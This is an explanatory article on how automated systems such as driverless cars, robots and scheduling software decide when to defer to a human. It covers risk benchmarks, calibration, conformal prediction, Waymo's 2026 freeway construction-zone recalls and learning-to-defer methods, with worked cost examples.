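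Ordinary driving compares poorly with these figures. The press release *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, from the US road safety agency NHTSA, estimates 36,640 deaths for the year. In a population of about 340 million, that is a yearly risk of around 1 in 9,300, slightly above the British limit for the public. The comparison is loose, since many of the dead were drivers who chose to travel and some were drunk, but it does show that "as safe as today's roads" is a lenient standard.

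Driverless cars are usually judged against human drivers. A German government ethics commission concluded in 2017 that licensing automated driving is justifiable only if it promises less harm than human driving, a condition called a positive risk balance. How much safer the cars should be is disputed. A RAND report of the same year argued for deploying them once they are about 10% safer, because more people would die during the wait for near-perfect cars. Research by Liu and colleagues in 2018 suggested that the public might tolerate cars four or five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept them only if they were a hundred times as safe.

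Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that a positive risk balance is necessary but not sufficient. In one of their hypothetical cases, road deaths fall by half, but every person harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus, so risk has moved onto a vulnerable group. In another, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death happens because a driverless car rolled through a stop sign. That is negligent driving, and it would put a human driver in court however well they had driven on other days.

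A carmaker can also credit a good average safety record to the wrong technology. Suppose a car with automatic emergency braking is much safer than the typical older car, but its self-driving software makes it slightly less safe. The car is still safer than the national average, so its maker can advertise the software as a safety improvement. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis by Noah Goodall in which early users of one automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than off, after adjustment.

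A limit on the risk to particular groups deals directly with the school-bus case. A 2020 European Commission report on ethics recommended that no category of road user should face more harm than before, even if total harm falls. Goodall gives the example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians. Banning it under this rule would protect the pedestrians, but 900 more people would die overall.

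Legal requirements aside, whether that trade is acceptable depends largely on whether the extra deaths are avoidable. If a software change could prevent them at reasonable cost, the developer doesn't have to choose between the two groups and has no excuse for leaving the fault in place. If no fix exists, the only objection left is unfairness, and 900 lives is a lot to weigh against that. Group limits suit deferral because a threshold is easy to vary. A car can ask for help or slow down at a lower chance of error near a school bus than near an empty van.

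### From a death rate to a threshold

To use a death rate per mile, the designer of a threshold has to convert it into a rate per decision. NHTSA puts the 2025 death rate at 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles. At 30 mph, a car takes about 3.3 million hours to cover that distance, so the rate is about 3.3 deaths per 10 million hours. If the car makes 1,000 safety-relevant decisions an hour, which is purely an assumption, it would match the human rate at about one death per 3 billion decisions.

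The newest figure hardly changes this. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026, or one death per 3.3 billion decisions. The assumed number of decisions per hour matters much more. At 10,000 an hour, the allowed failure rate per decision is ten times lower.

Most wrong decisions kill nobody. If one in 1,000 is fatal, the car can make about one wrong decision in every 3 million and still match the human death rate. That is an average, though, and a few decisions may account for most of the risk, as with the delivery slots.

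Suppose 999 of the hour's decisions are easy, each with a 1 in 100 million chance of error, and one is hard, with a 1 in 1,000 chance. Acting alone, the car makes about three times as many errors as the allowance permits, nearly all of them in the hard case. If it passes that case to an assistant who is wrong once in 10,000 times, errors fall to a third of the allowance. The car would hand over only the hard case under any threshold between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 1,000, so the accepted death rate alone does not determine the threshold.

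The national average is also a poor benchmark for a particular street. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), human drivers on surface streets in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of those in Boston. Across the 50 largest US urban areas, the rate on surface streets is 2.3 times that on freeways. An allowed failure rate that matches human drivers in Memphis would be far too high for Boston.

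### Proving that a rare event is rare

Once a company has chosen a failure rate, it must show that its vehicles meet it. In 2016, the RAND Corporation calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the human rate, then 1.09 per 100 million miles. If the true rate is r per mile, the chance of no deaths in n miles is about e^(−rn). Setting this to 5% gives rn ≈ 3, so n is about 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million. RAND estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

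Evidence that a fleet is more dangerous than human drivers can come much sooner than evidence that it is as safe. A fleet that matches the human death rate has only about a 3% chance of a death in its first 3 million miles, so a death that early is evidence that the fleet is worse. Because even a fleet that is somewhat worse would probably cover that distance without a death, a clean record is barely evidence of safety. Koopman and Widen make a similar point about the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, well before a death would be expected at the human rate.

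Testing cannot establish aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours, since it would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. Aircraft engineers rely on analysis instead. If two channels each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But two neural networks trained on similar data may well miss the same cyclist, so a car designer can't simply multiply their error rates.

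Failures across a fleet are not independent either. Koopman and Widen warn that a faulty update, an overloaded phone network or a power cut that darkens traffic signals could affect hundreds of identical cars at once. The San Francisco outage was such a case. A good record over years of driving can be weak evidence of how a fleet will handle such an event, and after each software update it is also unclear how much of the earlier mileage still counts.

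Injuries are far more common than deaths, so it takes fewer miles to compare injury rates. The latest peer-reviewed results come from Waymo's own researchers. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compared 127 million driverless miles, up to September 2025, with human driving in the same places at the same times. In *Rise of the machines*, an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024. They read the crash reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

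| Study | Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanlon and colleagues | Any injury | 82% lower | 77% to 88% |
| Scanlon and colleagues | Airbag deployment | 86% lower | 80% to 93% |
| Scanlon and colleagues | Serious or fatal injury | 90% lower | 78% to 100% |
| Teoh and colleagues | Reportable to police | 68% lower | 60% to 75% |
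| Teoh and colleagues | Non-fatal injury | 81% lower | 68% to 89% |

The studies agree despite using different methods, which strengthens their findings, although both depend on mileage that Waymo supplies. Adjusting for time of day favours Waymo because human drivers with the same mix of places and hours would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the overall average. The comparison is also biased towards Waymo because nearly half of its cars in the police-reportable crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure.

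Insurance claims partly address the risk-subsidy objection. Waymo cites a study over 25 million miles in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have modern safety features. The advantage would presumably be smaller against an alert and sober driver. Teoh and colleagues also caution that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a fleet "safe".

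Evidence about particular groups takes longer to gather. In the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied, Waymo's crash rate with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but this came from three crashes and the interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69. The cars could have been much safer for cyclists than human drivers or much more dangerous, so a regulator applying a group limit then would have had almost no evidence to use. By June 2026, after 271.3 million miles, Waymo had counted 9 crashes that injured cyclists, where human drivers would have had about 65.

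The evidence on deaths is still inconclusive. Waymo's cars have now driven close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if there have been no deaths. Waymo reports deaths together with serious injuries and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

These rates describe the whole service, including remote assistance and stops made when the software is uncertain, so they can't show whether any particular threshold is right. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often, and the confidence interval for the second figure just includes no difference. Of the 64 police-reportable crashes, 28 happened while the Waymo was stationary. Many of those cars were probably waiting at a light, but the figures are a reason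 not to assume that stopping is free of risk. Like police data on human drivers, Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touches the car being studied. It would not count a crash between two other drivers trying to avoid a Waymo that had stopped at a dark junction because its software was uncertain.

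## How can a system tell that it is likely to be wrong?

Applying a threshold requires an estimate of p for the decision the system is about to make, whereas a crash rate describes a whole fleet over millions of miles.

### Where an estimate of p comes from

The error estimate that takes the least extra computation comes from the model's own output. A network that labels objects gives each label a raw score. A standard formula called softmax converts the scores into shares of 100% by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. If the raw scores are 4 for a traffic cone, 1 for a signpost and 0 for a cyclist, the shares are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Read as probabilities, these shares give "cone" a 6.4% chance of being wrong. But the shares always add up to 100%, even when none of the labels fits the object. A network with no label for mattresses might also give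 a mattress a 93.6% share for "cone".

Designers can also train several models and compare their outputs. Suppose five networks estimate the probability that a lane is closed. Four output 1% and the fifth outputs 60%. The average is 12.8%, but the disagreement is itself a sign that the estimate may be wrong. This method takes about five times the computing of a single network, and networks trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

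A detector for unfamiliar input measures how far a new scene lies from the training examples, usually by comparing the network's internal features. Someone still has to decide what value of p to assign to an unfamiliar scene, because the distance is not a probability. Yu and colleagues set a minimum of 50%. Unfamiliar scenes can also be easier to handle than familiar ones. A street decorated for a festival may be simple to drive down despite being unlike anything in the training data, while a closed freeway lane may be hard even though it contains only familiar asphalt, paint and cones.

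Separate monitors can check the system from outside. One might compare sensors and raise an alarm when lidar, which measures distance with lasers, detects a solid object where the camera software reports open road. Another might test the planned path against a simple rule, such as never driving between two cones. A monitor that works on different principles is less likely to miss the same things as the main model, but it catches only the faults its designers anticipated. It also usually gives only a yes-or-no alarm, so the company needs records to learn how often an alarm means a real error.

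### Calibration

Estimates of p are calibrated if they match how often decisions turn out wrong. For example, about 5% of the decisions given a 5% chance of error should be wrong. To check this, a company groups past decisions by their stated chance of error and counts the mistakes in each group. The table shows this check for 1,250 hypothetical delivery slots.

| Stated chance of error | Slots | Errors expected | Errors found | Observed error rate |
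|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 50 | 5% |
| 5% | 200 | 10 | 20 | 10% |
| 20% | 50 | 10 | 15 | 30% |

This software is overconfident in every group. Suppose a missed slot costs $40 and a planner who never errs costs 80 cents per slot, which gives a threshold of 2%. All 1,000 slots in the first row stay with the software, and the 50 misses cost $2,000. Sending those slots to the planner would have cost $800. The threshold is correct for these costs, so the extra $1,200 comes entirely from the software underestimating the risk.

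Chuan Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that neural networks of the time were often overconfident, and that a simple correction removed much of the problem. The correction divides all the raw scores by one number, which the designer chooses to fit cases held back from training. Dividing the scores in the cone example by 2 lowers the share for "cone" from 93.6% to 73.6% and leaves the order of the labels unchanged.

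An estimate can be well calibrated and still not be useful. The scheduler described earlier, which is wrong about 2% of its slots, would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every slot a 2% chance of error. Every slot would then fall on the same side of any threshold, so the scheduler would hand the planner either all of them or none.

Scores that are calibrated on average can also be badly wrong for a particular group. Of 1,000 slots scored at 1%, the true chance of error might be 0.5% for 950 and 10.5% for the other 50, which are all on streets with roadworks. The company would expect ten errors and find about ten. It would have to check the streets with roadworks separately to discover the problem.

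### Chances too small to check

In the junction example, the threshold was about 1 in 10,000 when the assistant was wrong once in 10,000 times. If a company tests its software on 10,000 cases scored at exactly that level, and the scores are right, it should expect one error and has a 37% chance of seeing none. By the same calculation as RAND's for road deaths, a test with no errors rules out only error rates above about 1 in 3,300. With an assistant who is never wrong, the threshold was 1 in 2 million, so a comparable check would need 2 million cases without an error, all with scores near the threshold.

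The test's answers also have to be more reliable than the software. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong. At that rate, 10,000 cases would contain about 330 wrong labels, and a single real error by the software would be hard to pick out among them.

Developers can collect hard cases on purpose or build them in simulation. This gives them more errors to study, but the error rate in these tests differs from the error rate on the road. To estimate the road rate from the test rate, they need to know how common each kind of hard case is on the road, and often they don't. A stated one-in-a-million chance of error is therefore usually an extrapolation from much more frequent mistakes.

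### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the 1990s onwards, replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers. The set contains the right answer at least as often as the designer chooses, say 90% of the time. This guarantee holds even if the model's scores aren't calibrated.

1. Set aside n past cases with known answers that the model did not train on. These are the calibration data.
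2. For each case, compute 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A high value means that the model did badly.
3. Sort these values from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the accepted rate of misses. Call this value q.
4. In a new case, keep every answer for which 1 minus the model's probability is no more than q.

With 99 calibration cases and an α of 10%, the cutoff is the 90th value (100 × 0.9). If that value is 0.75, the set keeps every answer to which the model assigns a probability of at least 25%. A system can then act if only one answer remains in the set and defer to a person otherwise.

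If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This guarantee still holds when the model is overconfident, but q is higher, so the sets are bigger and the system asks more often.

Setting a very low α still requires a lot of calibration data. For an α of 1 in 10,000, the position in step 3 is higher than n unless there are at least 9,999 calibration cases. With fewer, the method has to keep every possible answer, so the system always requests human help.

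The guarantee also holds only on average across cases. Suppose a car's prediction sets contain the right answer at 91% of 9,900 ordinary junctions and at none of 100 dark ones. The overall rate is 90.09%, which still meets the 90% target.

Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, extends the idea from misses to any loss that has a maximum. The designer picks the least cautious setting that satisfies

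(nR + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where R is the average loss on the calibration data at that setting, B is the largest possible loss, and α is now the highest acceptable average loss. Suppose a parcel company has records of 999 deliveries and counts a loss of 1 whenever the software would have acted alone and missed the slot. To keep such misses to 2%, it needs (misses + 1)/1,000 to be at most 0.02, so it can raise the threshold until 19 of the past deliveries would have gone wrong this way. The 2% refers to all deliveries. If the software handles only half of them alone, up to 4% of those may fail.

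When losses are measured in dollars, B, the worst possible loss, can dominate the formula. If the worst loss is a $4,000 insulin delivery, then with 999 past cases the formula adds $4 to the average loss that the company has to assume. At a junction where the worst loss is one death, valued at $14.2 million, it adds $14.20 per decision even with a million past cases, far more than the $1 call to an assistant. The method also requires that a more cautious setting never increase the loss. That is true if the planner is always right, but a fallible planner will sometimes spoil a decision that the software would have got right.

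Both methods assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases. If a company calibrates its scheduler in June and uses it in December traffic, the 90th value out of 99 no longer corresponds to a 90% probability. In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed adjusting the setting after every outcome. With a target of 10%, each miss makes the system more cautious by nine small steps and each success makes it less cautious by one, so in the long run about one case in ten is a miss. This works well for a scheduler, which gets its results by the evening, but poorly at a junction, because the system becomes more cautious only after a mistake.

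### Robots that ask for help

The best-known use of conformal prediction for deferral is KnowNo, which Allen Ren and colleagues at Princeton University and Google DeepMind presented in 2023. In one example, a person asks a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. A language model writes possible next steps as multiple-choice options, including "none of these", and gives each a probability. Conformal prediction then removes the options below a cut-off. If the cut-off is 25% and the model gives 55% to the plastic bowl and 38% to the metal one (hypothetical figures), both remain and the robot asks which bowl the person means.

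In simulations and on real robots, KnowNo reached its target success rates with 10% to 24% less human help than the methods Ren and colleagues compared it with. The guarantee depends on the person answering correctly and on new tasks resembling those in the calibration data. A robot in a kitchen has time to ask for help and can wait without getting in anyone's way.

Researchers have since tried to loosen these conditions. ConformalDAgger (Michelle Zhao and colleagues, 2025) keeps adjusting its estimate of uncertainty while a robot arm is working, even if the human teacher corrects the arm only occasionally. When the teacher changed how they did the task, the robot asked for help more often than robots using older methods, and so learned the new behaviour sooner. SAFE (Qiao Gu and colleagues, 2025) is for models that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. It uses examples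 of successful and failed tasks to train a small network to predict failure from the main model's internal features, then uses conformal prediction to set an alarm level for each moment of the task. The robot can therefore stop partway through a task that is going wrong, but the network needs examples of failure, which are dangerous to collect on a freeway.

### Estimating the loss of a single case

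The basic threshold formula multiplies p by a loss L that is the same for every mistake. *Calibrating Conditional Risk* (Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the expected loss of each case directly. This conditional risk, g(x), is the average loss that the model's prediction would cause over all cases with the same features x. As in the general form of Chow's rule, the system defers if g(x) exceeds c, the cost of asking. A van with a 10% chance of being slightly late, at a cost of $5, and a 1% chance of missing its slot, at a cost of $40, has a conditional risk of 90 cents.

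Nobody can observe g(x) directly, because a particular van on a particular afternoon either makes its slot or misses it. Vasilyev and colleagues estimate it by training a second model on the losses of the first. Each recorded loss is a noisy measurement of g(x), but the measurements are right on average, so ordinary regression can estimate g(x). In their main tests, they used half the data to train the predictor, 40% to train the loss estimator and 10% for testing. Where the possible answers form a fixed list, a system can instead estimate the probability of each answer, multiply each probability by the loss that answer would cause, and add up the results.

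One of the eight public datasets in these tests concerns the energy needs of buildings. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had an average loss of 0.32 when it always acted alone. With a penalty of 0.20 each time the system asked, adding a second random forest to estimate the first one's losses reduced the average loss, including penalties, to 0.14. This was lower than always acting or always asking. Results were much worse with a simple linear model in both roles. With a penalty of 2.0 for asking, that pair's average loss was 2.17, so always asking would have been better. Replacing only the loss estimator with a random forest reduced the average to 1.29.

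Vasilyev and colleagues also report that one of their combinations matched or beat a leading earlier method in 30 of 32 settings. Some of these results are less impressive than they sound. On concrete-strength data, both methods scored the same as asking every time, to two decimal places, at all four penalties for asking, probably because both asked about nearly everything.

In Vasilyev and colleagues' tests on small photographs, recalibration of the kind that Guo and colleagues recommended made the loss estimates worse. For the weakest classifier, the estimates' average error rose from 0.28 to 1.71. Vasilyev and colleagues suggest that recalibration works on groups of cases and can distort the estimates for individual ones. A company that recalibrates its software should therefore check that its deferral decisions now lead to lower losses.

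Vasilyev and colleagues found that better loss estimates generally reduced the overall penalty when a system could defer, though their figures include an exception. With a penalty of 0.2 for asking, an image classifier's overall penalty was 0.22 when a network of the same design estimated its losses and 0.13 when a network of a different design did, although the second network's estimates had the larger average error. With a penalty of 2.0 for asking, the network of the same design gave the better result. For deferral, an estimate only has to fall on the right side of the threshold, so even large errors do no harm if they don't move it to the wrong side.

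In all these tests, the training and test cases came from the same source. A road can change overnight.

### Waymo's freeway construction zones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Its engineering director, Pierre Kreitmann, said at the time that collisions are more severe at freeway speeds and that construction and police activity can differ there (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

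In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reported that its cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs in six events on 11 and 19 April and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving after both sets of events, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles.

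The filing attributes the May entries to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" and/or failing to recognise the construction zone. Waymo does not say how many of the seven cars had each problem, although the difference matters for deferral.

A car that fails to recognise a construction zone treats a closed lane as open. Its estimate of p is low, so it doesn't hand over control, and a stricter threshold would hardly help. If the closed lane gets the same score as thousands of open ones, the company can only catch the error by sending all of those cases to a person.

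A car can recognise the zone but wrongly rank another hazard higher because its designers underestimated a loss. Suppose a truck ahead is braking, and staying in the lane carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $200,000 collision, an expected loss of $200. The car assigns a 90% probability to the next lane being closed, but its designers set the loss from entering a closed lane at $100. Moving over therefore has an expected loss of $90, so the car moves over. If the designers had instead allowed for a 1 in 1,000 chance that entering a closed lane would kill a worker, a loss of $14.2 million, the expected loss would have been $12,780 and the car would have stayed in its lane. Better calibration would not have revealed the error, because the car's probabilities are the same in both versions and only the losses differ.

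Waymo had already reported a similar fault in May, in which the software detected a danger but responded to it wrongly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars might slow down without stopping on faster roads after detecting a lane that was possibly too flooded to cross.

Elliot Slade, a passenger, told CBS News about a ride through a construction zone in May (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The car sped up although there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance. This suggests that its estimate of p may have been low, since a car with a high estimate would presumably have slowed down or stopped.

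The June remedy dealt with both causes. Waymo improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them priority over other freeway hazards, and made its cars slow down when they detect that they may be in one. Slowing down is a sensible response to a weak signal because it is much less disruptive than stopping, so it is justified at a much lower level of suspicion. The company also improved its information about planned closures and enabled more remote assistance for cars that enter a zone. However, the closure information helps only with closures it includes, and assistance that starts after a car has entered a zone cannot keep it out.

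Waymo began to resume freeway operations on 25 June and started carrying passengers on freeways again on 29 July, first in Phoenix. *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix* reports that software upgrades, simulation and testing preceded the passengers' return.

The testing did not prevent a recurrence. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes at least eight times between 1 October and 6 November, according to a second recall filing cited in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). On 6 November, Waymo changed its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes marked as closed with cones.

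California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars in the state, banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the department cited three cars that drove into a construction zone on 5 November and one that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles slowing traffic the next day. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to CBS News, the department also noted that the incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over the May events. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets.

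None of the 11 autumn entries caused a collision or an injury, and Waymo's overall crash record remains much better than that of human drivers. But the entries came in clusters, and the 13 in the spring fell on three dates, with five on one day and seven on another. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so a calibration check that treats each car as an independent case will overstate how much the company knows. A test using data from a week without such closures might have found no errors.

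Waymo filed a second recall on the same day in November. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer directing traffic, who was then briefly hidden from view. A car that relies only on what it can see at that moment may stop waiting once the officer is hidden.

Waymo was still working on a full remedy for the closed lanes at the end of November. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, which the company is keeping off freeways for now (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). This removes freeways from the operational design domain, so it works even when a car's estimate of p is badly wrong. However, it could change the routes, length and cost of rides, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

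## How is a deferral threshold chosen, tested and adjusted?

The threshold formula is only as good as its estimates of p, L, c and h. A company can test these estimates together by calculating what each possible threshold would have cost across past decisions with known outcomes.

### Pricing each possible threshold

Suppose a parcel company has records of 10,000 scheduling decisions that its software made alone, 300 of them wrong. As in the earlier delivery example, a missed slot costs $40, a planner's attention costs $2, and the planner gets 2% of cases wrong. The company sorts the decisions by estimated p, from highest to lowest, and calculates what the total cost would have been if the planner had taken the top 500, the top 1,000 and so on.

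| Decisions deferred | Software errors caught | Error rate among the rest | Cost of remaining software errors | Cost of planner's time | Cost of planner's errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.0% | $12,000 | $0 | $0 | $12,000 |
| 500 | 130 | 1.8% | $6,800 | $1,000 | $400 | $8,200 |
| 1,000 | 180 | 1.3% | $4,800 | $2,000 | $800 | $7,600 |
| 1,500 | 210 | 1.1% | $3,600 | $3,000 | $1,200 | $7,800 |
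| 3,000 | 255 | 0.6% | $1,800 | $6,000 | $2,400 | $10,200 |
| 10,000 | 300 | none left | $0 | $20,000 | $8,000 | $28,000 |

Deferring the riskiest 1,000 cases costs the least. Deferring the riskiest 3,000 catches 85% of the errors and costs less than never deferring, but it costs $2,600 more than deferring 1,000. The extra 2,000 cases contain only 75 errors, a rate of 3.75%, which is below the 7% threshold that the formula gives for these costs. Deferring one of them costs $2.80, including the cost of the planner's own mistakes, and saves $1.50 on average, so the company loses $1.30 on each. The average error rate across all 3,000 cases is 8.5%, above the threshold, only because the first 1,000 have a much higher error rate.

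This method uses the software's estimates only to rank the cases. If the software understated every risk by half, the same 1,000 cases would still come first. The company can use the score of the 1,000th case as the cut-off, even if that score is 3.5% and the real chance of error there is about 7%.

### Curves of error against coverage

A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among the decisions that the software keeps against its coverage, the share of decisions it makes alone. In the table, the error rate falls from 3% at full coverage to 1.3% at 90% and 0.6% at 70%. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), a study of software for cervical screening, draws the curve by calculating the error rate for the single most confident prediction, then for the two most confident, and so on until all predictions are included.

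A perfect ranking would put all 300 errors first. The company could then defer only those, at a total cost of $840. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) uses this ideal as a benchmark and gives five reasons why real systems fall short of it. Some outcomes are unpredictable, such as a crash that blocks the road after the van has left. The model may also be too simple, its scores may rank the cases badly, there may be too little test data, or conditions may have changed since training. Recalibration does little to fix bad ranking, because it usually rescales the scores without changing their order. Rabanser and Papernot found that improving the order requires richer information about each case or several different models.

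Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, where smaller is better. This area is of little use to a company that operates at 90% coverage. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) points out that a method can do best at 50% to 70% coverage, and so have a small area, but do worse than its rivals at 80%. The paper also counts errors on critical classes separately. A parcel company has reason to do the same, because a late insulin delivery and a late pair of shoes count equally in an ordinary curve.

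### Testing the choice

If a company tests hundreds of thresholds on the same records, the best result will be partly due to luck. The usual safeguard is to choose a threshold on one set of records, then measure its results on another set without changing it. *Audit-First VAPO* (2026), a paper on model training, does this and reports every threshold it declared in advance. One of those thresholds cut the risk to 1.08% but kept too few cases in every run.

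In the parcel example, the decisions ranked 1,001 to 1,500 include 30 errors, a rate of 6%. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 8%, so the company can't be sure that it is below the 7% threshold. This uncertainty doesn't matter much, because cases near the threshold cost almost as much to keep as to defer. Deferring these 500 adds only $200 to a total of $7,600. Deferring 3,000 cases, or none, would be a more expensive mistake.

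Precision matters more if the company has promised a maximum error rate. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which concerns software that identifies molecules from their mass spectra, uses an algorithm to compute a threshold from a target error rate and a required confidence level, then checks the error rate and coverage on separate data. Suppose the parcel company promises that no more than 1.5% of the slots its software handles alone will fail. At 90% coverage the observed rate is 1.33%, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 1.55%. The company would have to defer more cases, even though this would raise its expected cost.

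Old records also can't show how well planners will handle the cases that the software sends them. To find out, the company can run the software for a few weeks without showing planners its choices or which ones it flags as doubtful. The planners still decide every case. If they get 8% of the flagged cases wrong, since these are harder than average, the threshold rises from 7% to 13%, and the cheapest row of the table becomes the one with 500 deferrals.

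In a silent run, only the planner's choice is carried out, so when the software chooses differently, nobody learns whether its choice would have worked.

### Accept, review or reject

Many decisions are yes-or-no, and the software's score is the probability that "yes" is right. The designer then needs two cut-offs. The software accepts cases that score above the upper cut-off, rejects those below the lower one, and sends everything in between to a person.

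Suppose customers ask for same-day delivery and the software estimates the chance that a van can make it. Accepting a booking that fails costs $40, turning away one that would have succeeded costs $10 in lost profit, and having a planner who never errs review a request costs $2. The software should accept when the chance of failure is below 2/40, or 5%, so the upper cut-off is a 95% chance of success. It should reject when the chance of success is below 2/10, so the lower cut-off is 20%. Requests between the cut-offs go to the planner. This range extends closer to 100% than to 0% because a failed booking costs four times as much as a wrongly rejected one.

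*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, January 2026) instead chooses the two cut-offs that give the best results within a company's stated limit on how many cases its staff can review. Muric and Minton simulated 10,000 scores at a time, tried 900 pairs of cut-offs, and repeated each trial 100 times. They measured performance with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of accepted items that deserved acceptance with the share of deserving items that the system accepted. In their main simulation, reviewing 20% of cases gave an F1 of at most about 0.93, and each further review added less.

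The best cut-offs depend on the measure. To maximize the number of correct decisions, staff should review the scores closest to 50%. To maximize F1, the review zone usually has to move lower, because the best single cut-off for F1 is at or below 50%. The study's written objective counts only correct acceptances, so taken literally it would be maximized by accepting everything without review. The F1 results are more useful because F1 also penalizes wrong acceptances.

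Muric and Minton also applied the method to a working system that decides whether two database records refer to the same thing. They estimated that F1 would exceed 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs going to review, because the system was extremely confident about most pairs. They had no correct answers to check against, so they calculated the expected errors from the system's own scores, assuming that the scores were calibrated and the reviewers perfect. An overconfident system would look just as good by this method.

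*Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores* (2025) also uses two cut-offs. In its simulations, a higher penalty for errors consistently lowered coverage and raised accuracy, as the threshold formula predicts.

### Learning to defer

All these methods start from finished software and add a threshold. In learning to defer, designers train the model and the deferral rule together, so that cases go to people where people are stronger. The loss for each training case is

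(1 − d) × L × [model wrong] + d × (c + L × [person wrong])

where d is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it doesn't, and each bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Averaged over similar cases, the first part becomes pL and the second becomes c + hL, the same two quantities that the threshold formula compares. The difference is that h can now vary from case to case. The system learns where people tend to be right from records of their past decisions.

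Training the model and the deferral rule together matters most when the model is too simple to handle every case well. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases, in which the expert is perfect on the larger group. A simple model trained alone is fitted to both groups and does badly on each, whereas one trained with the deferral rule can leave the larger group to the expert and concentrate on the smaller one. In a depot, the planners might know the city-centre loading bays thoroughly, so the model could specialize in the suburbs.

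In *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, Mao (2025) traces the idea from Chow's reject rule to 2016 work by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri. They argued that a threshold on a model's confidence is generally not the best rule unless the model is itself the best possible, and proposed learning a separate rule for rejection.

The loss above is hard to minimize directly. Its brackets jump between 0 and 1, so a small change to the model usually leaves the loss where it was and gives the training process nothing to follow. Mozannar and Sontag's 2020 solution was to treat "defer" as one more label. The network divides 100% among the possible answers and "defer", and the training loss is

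−log(share for the right answer) − [person right] × log(share for "defer")

Training always rewards the right answer, and it also rewards deferring on cases the person got right. Suppose that for some kind of case the model's best answer is right 70% of the time and the person is right 90% of the time. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the share for the best answer settles at 0.7/1.9, or 37%, and the share for "defer" at 0.9/1.9, or 47%. "Defer" has the larger share, so the system defers, which is correct if asking the person has no drawback of its own. Mozannar and Sontag proved that the method makes the correct choice in general under these conditions. They tested it on benchmark sets of photographs, offensive-language posts and chest X-rays, often with simulated experts.

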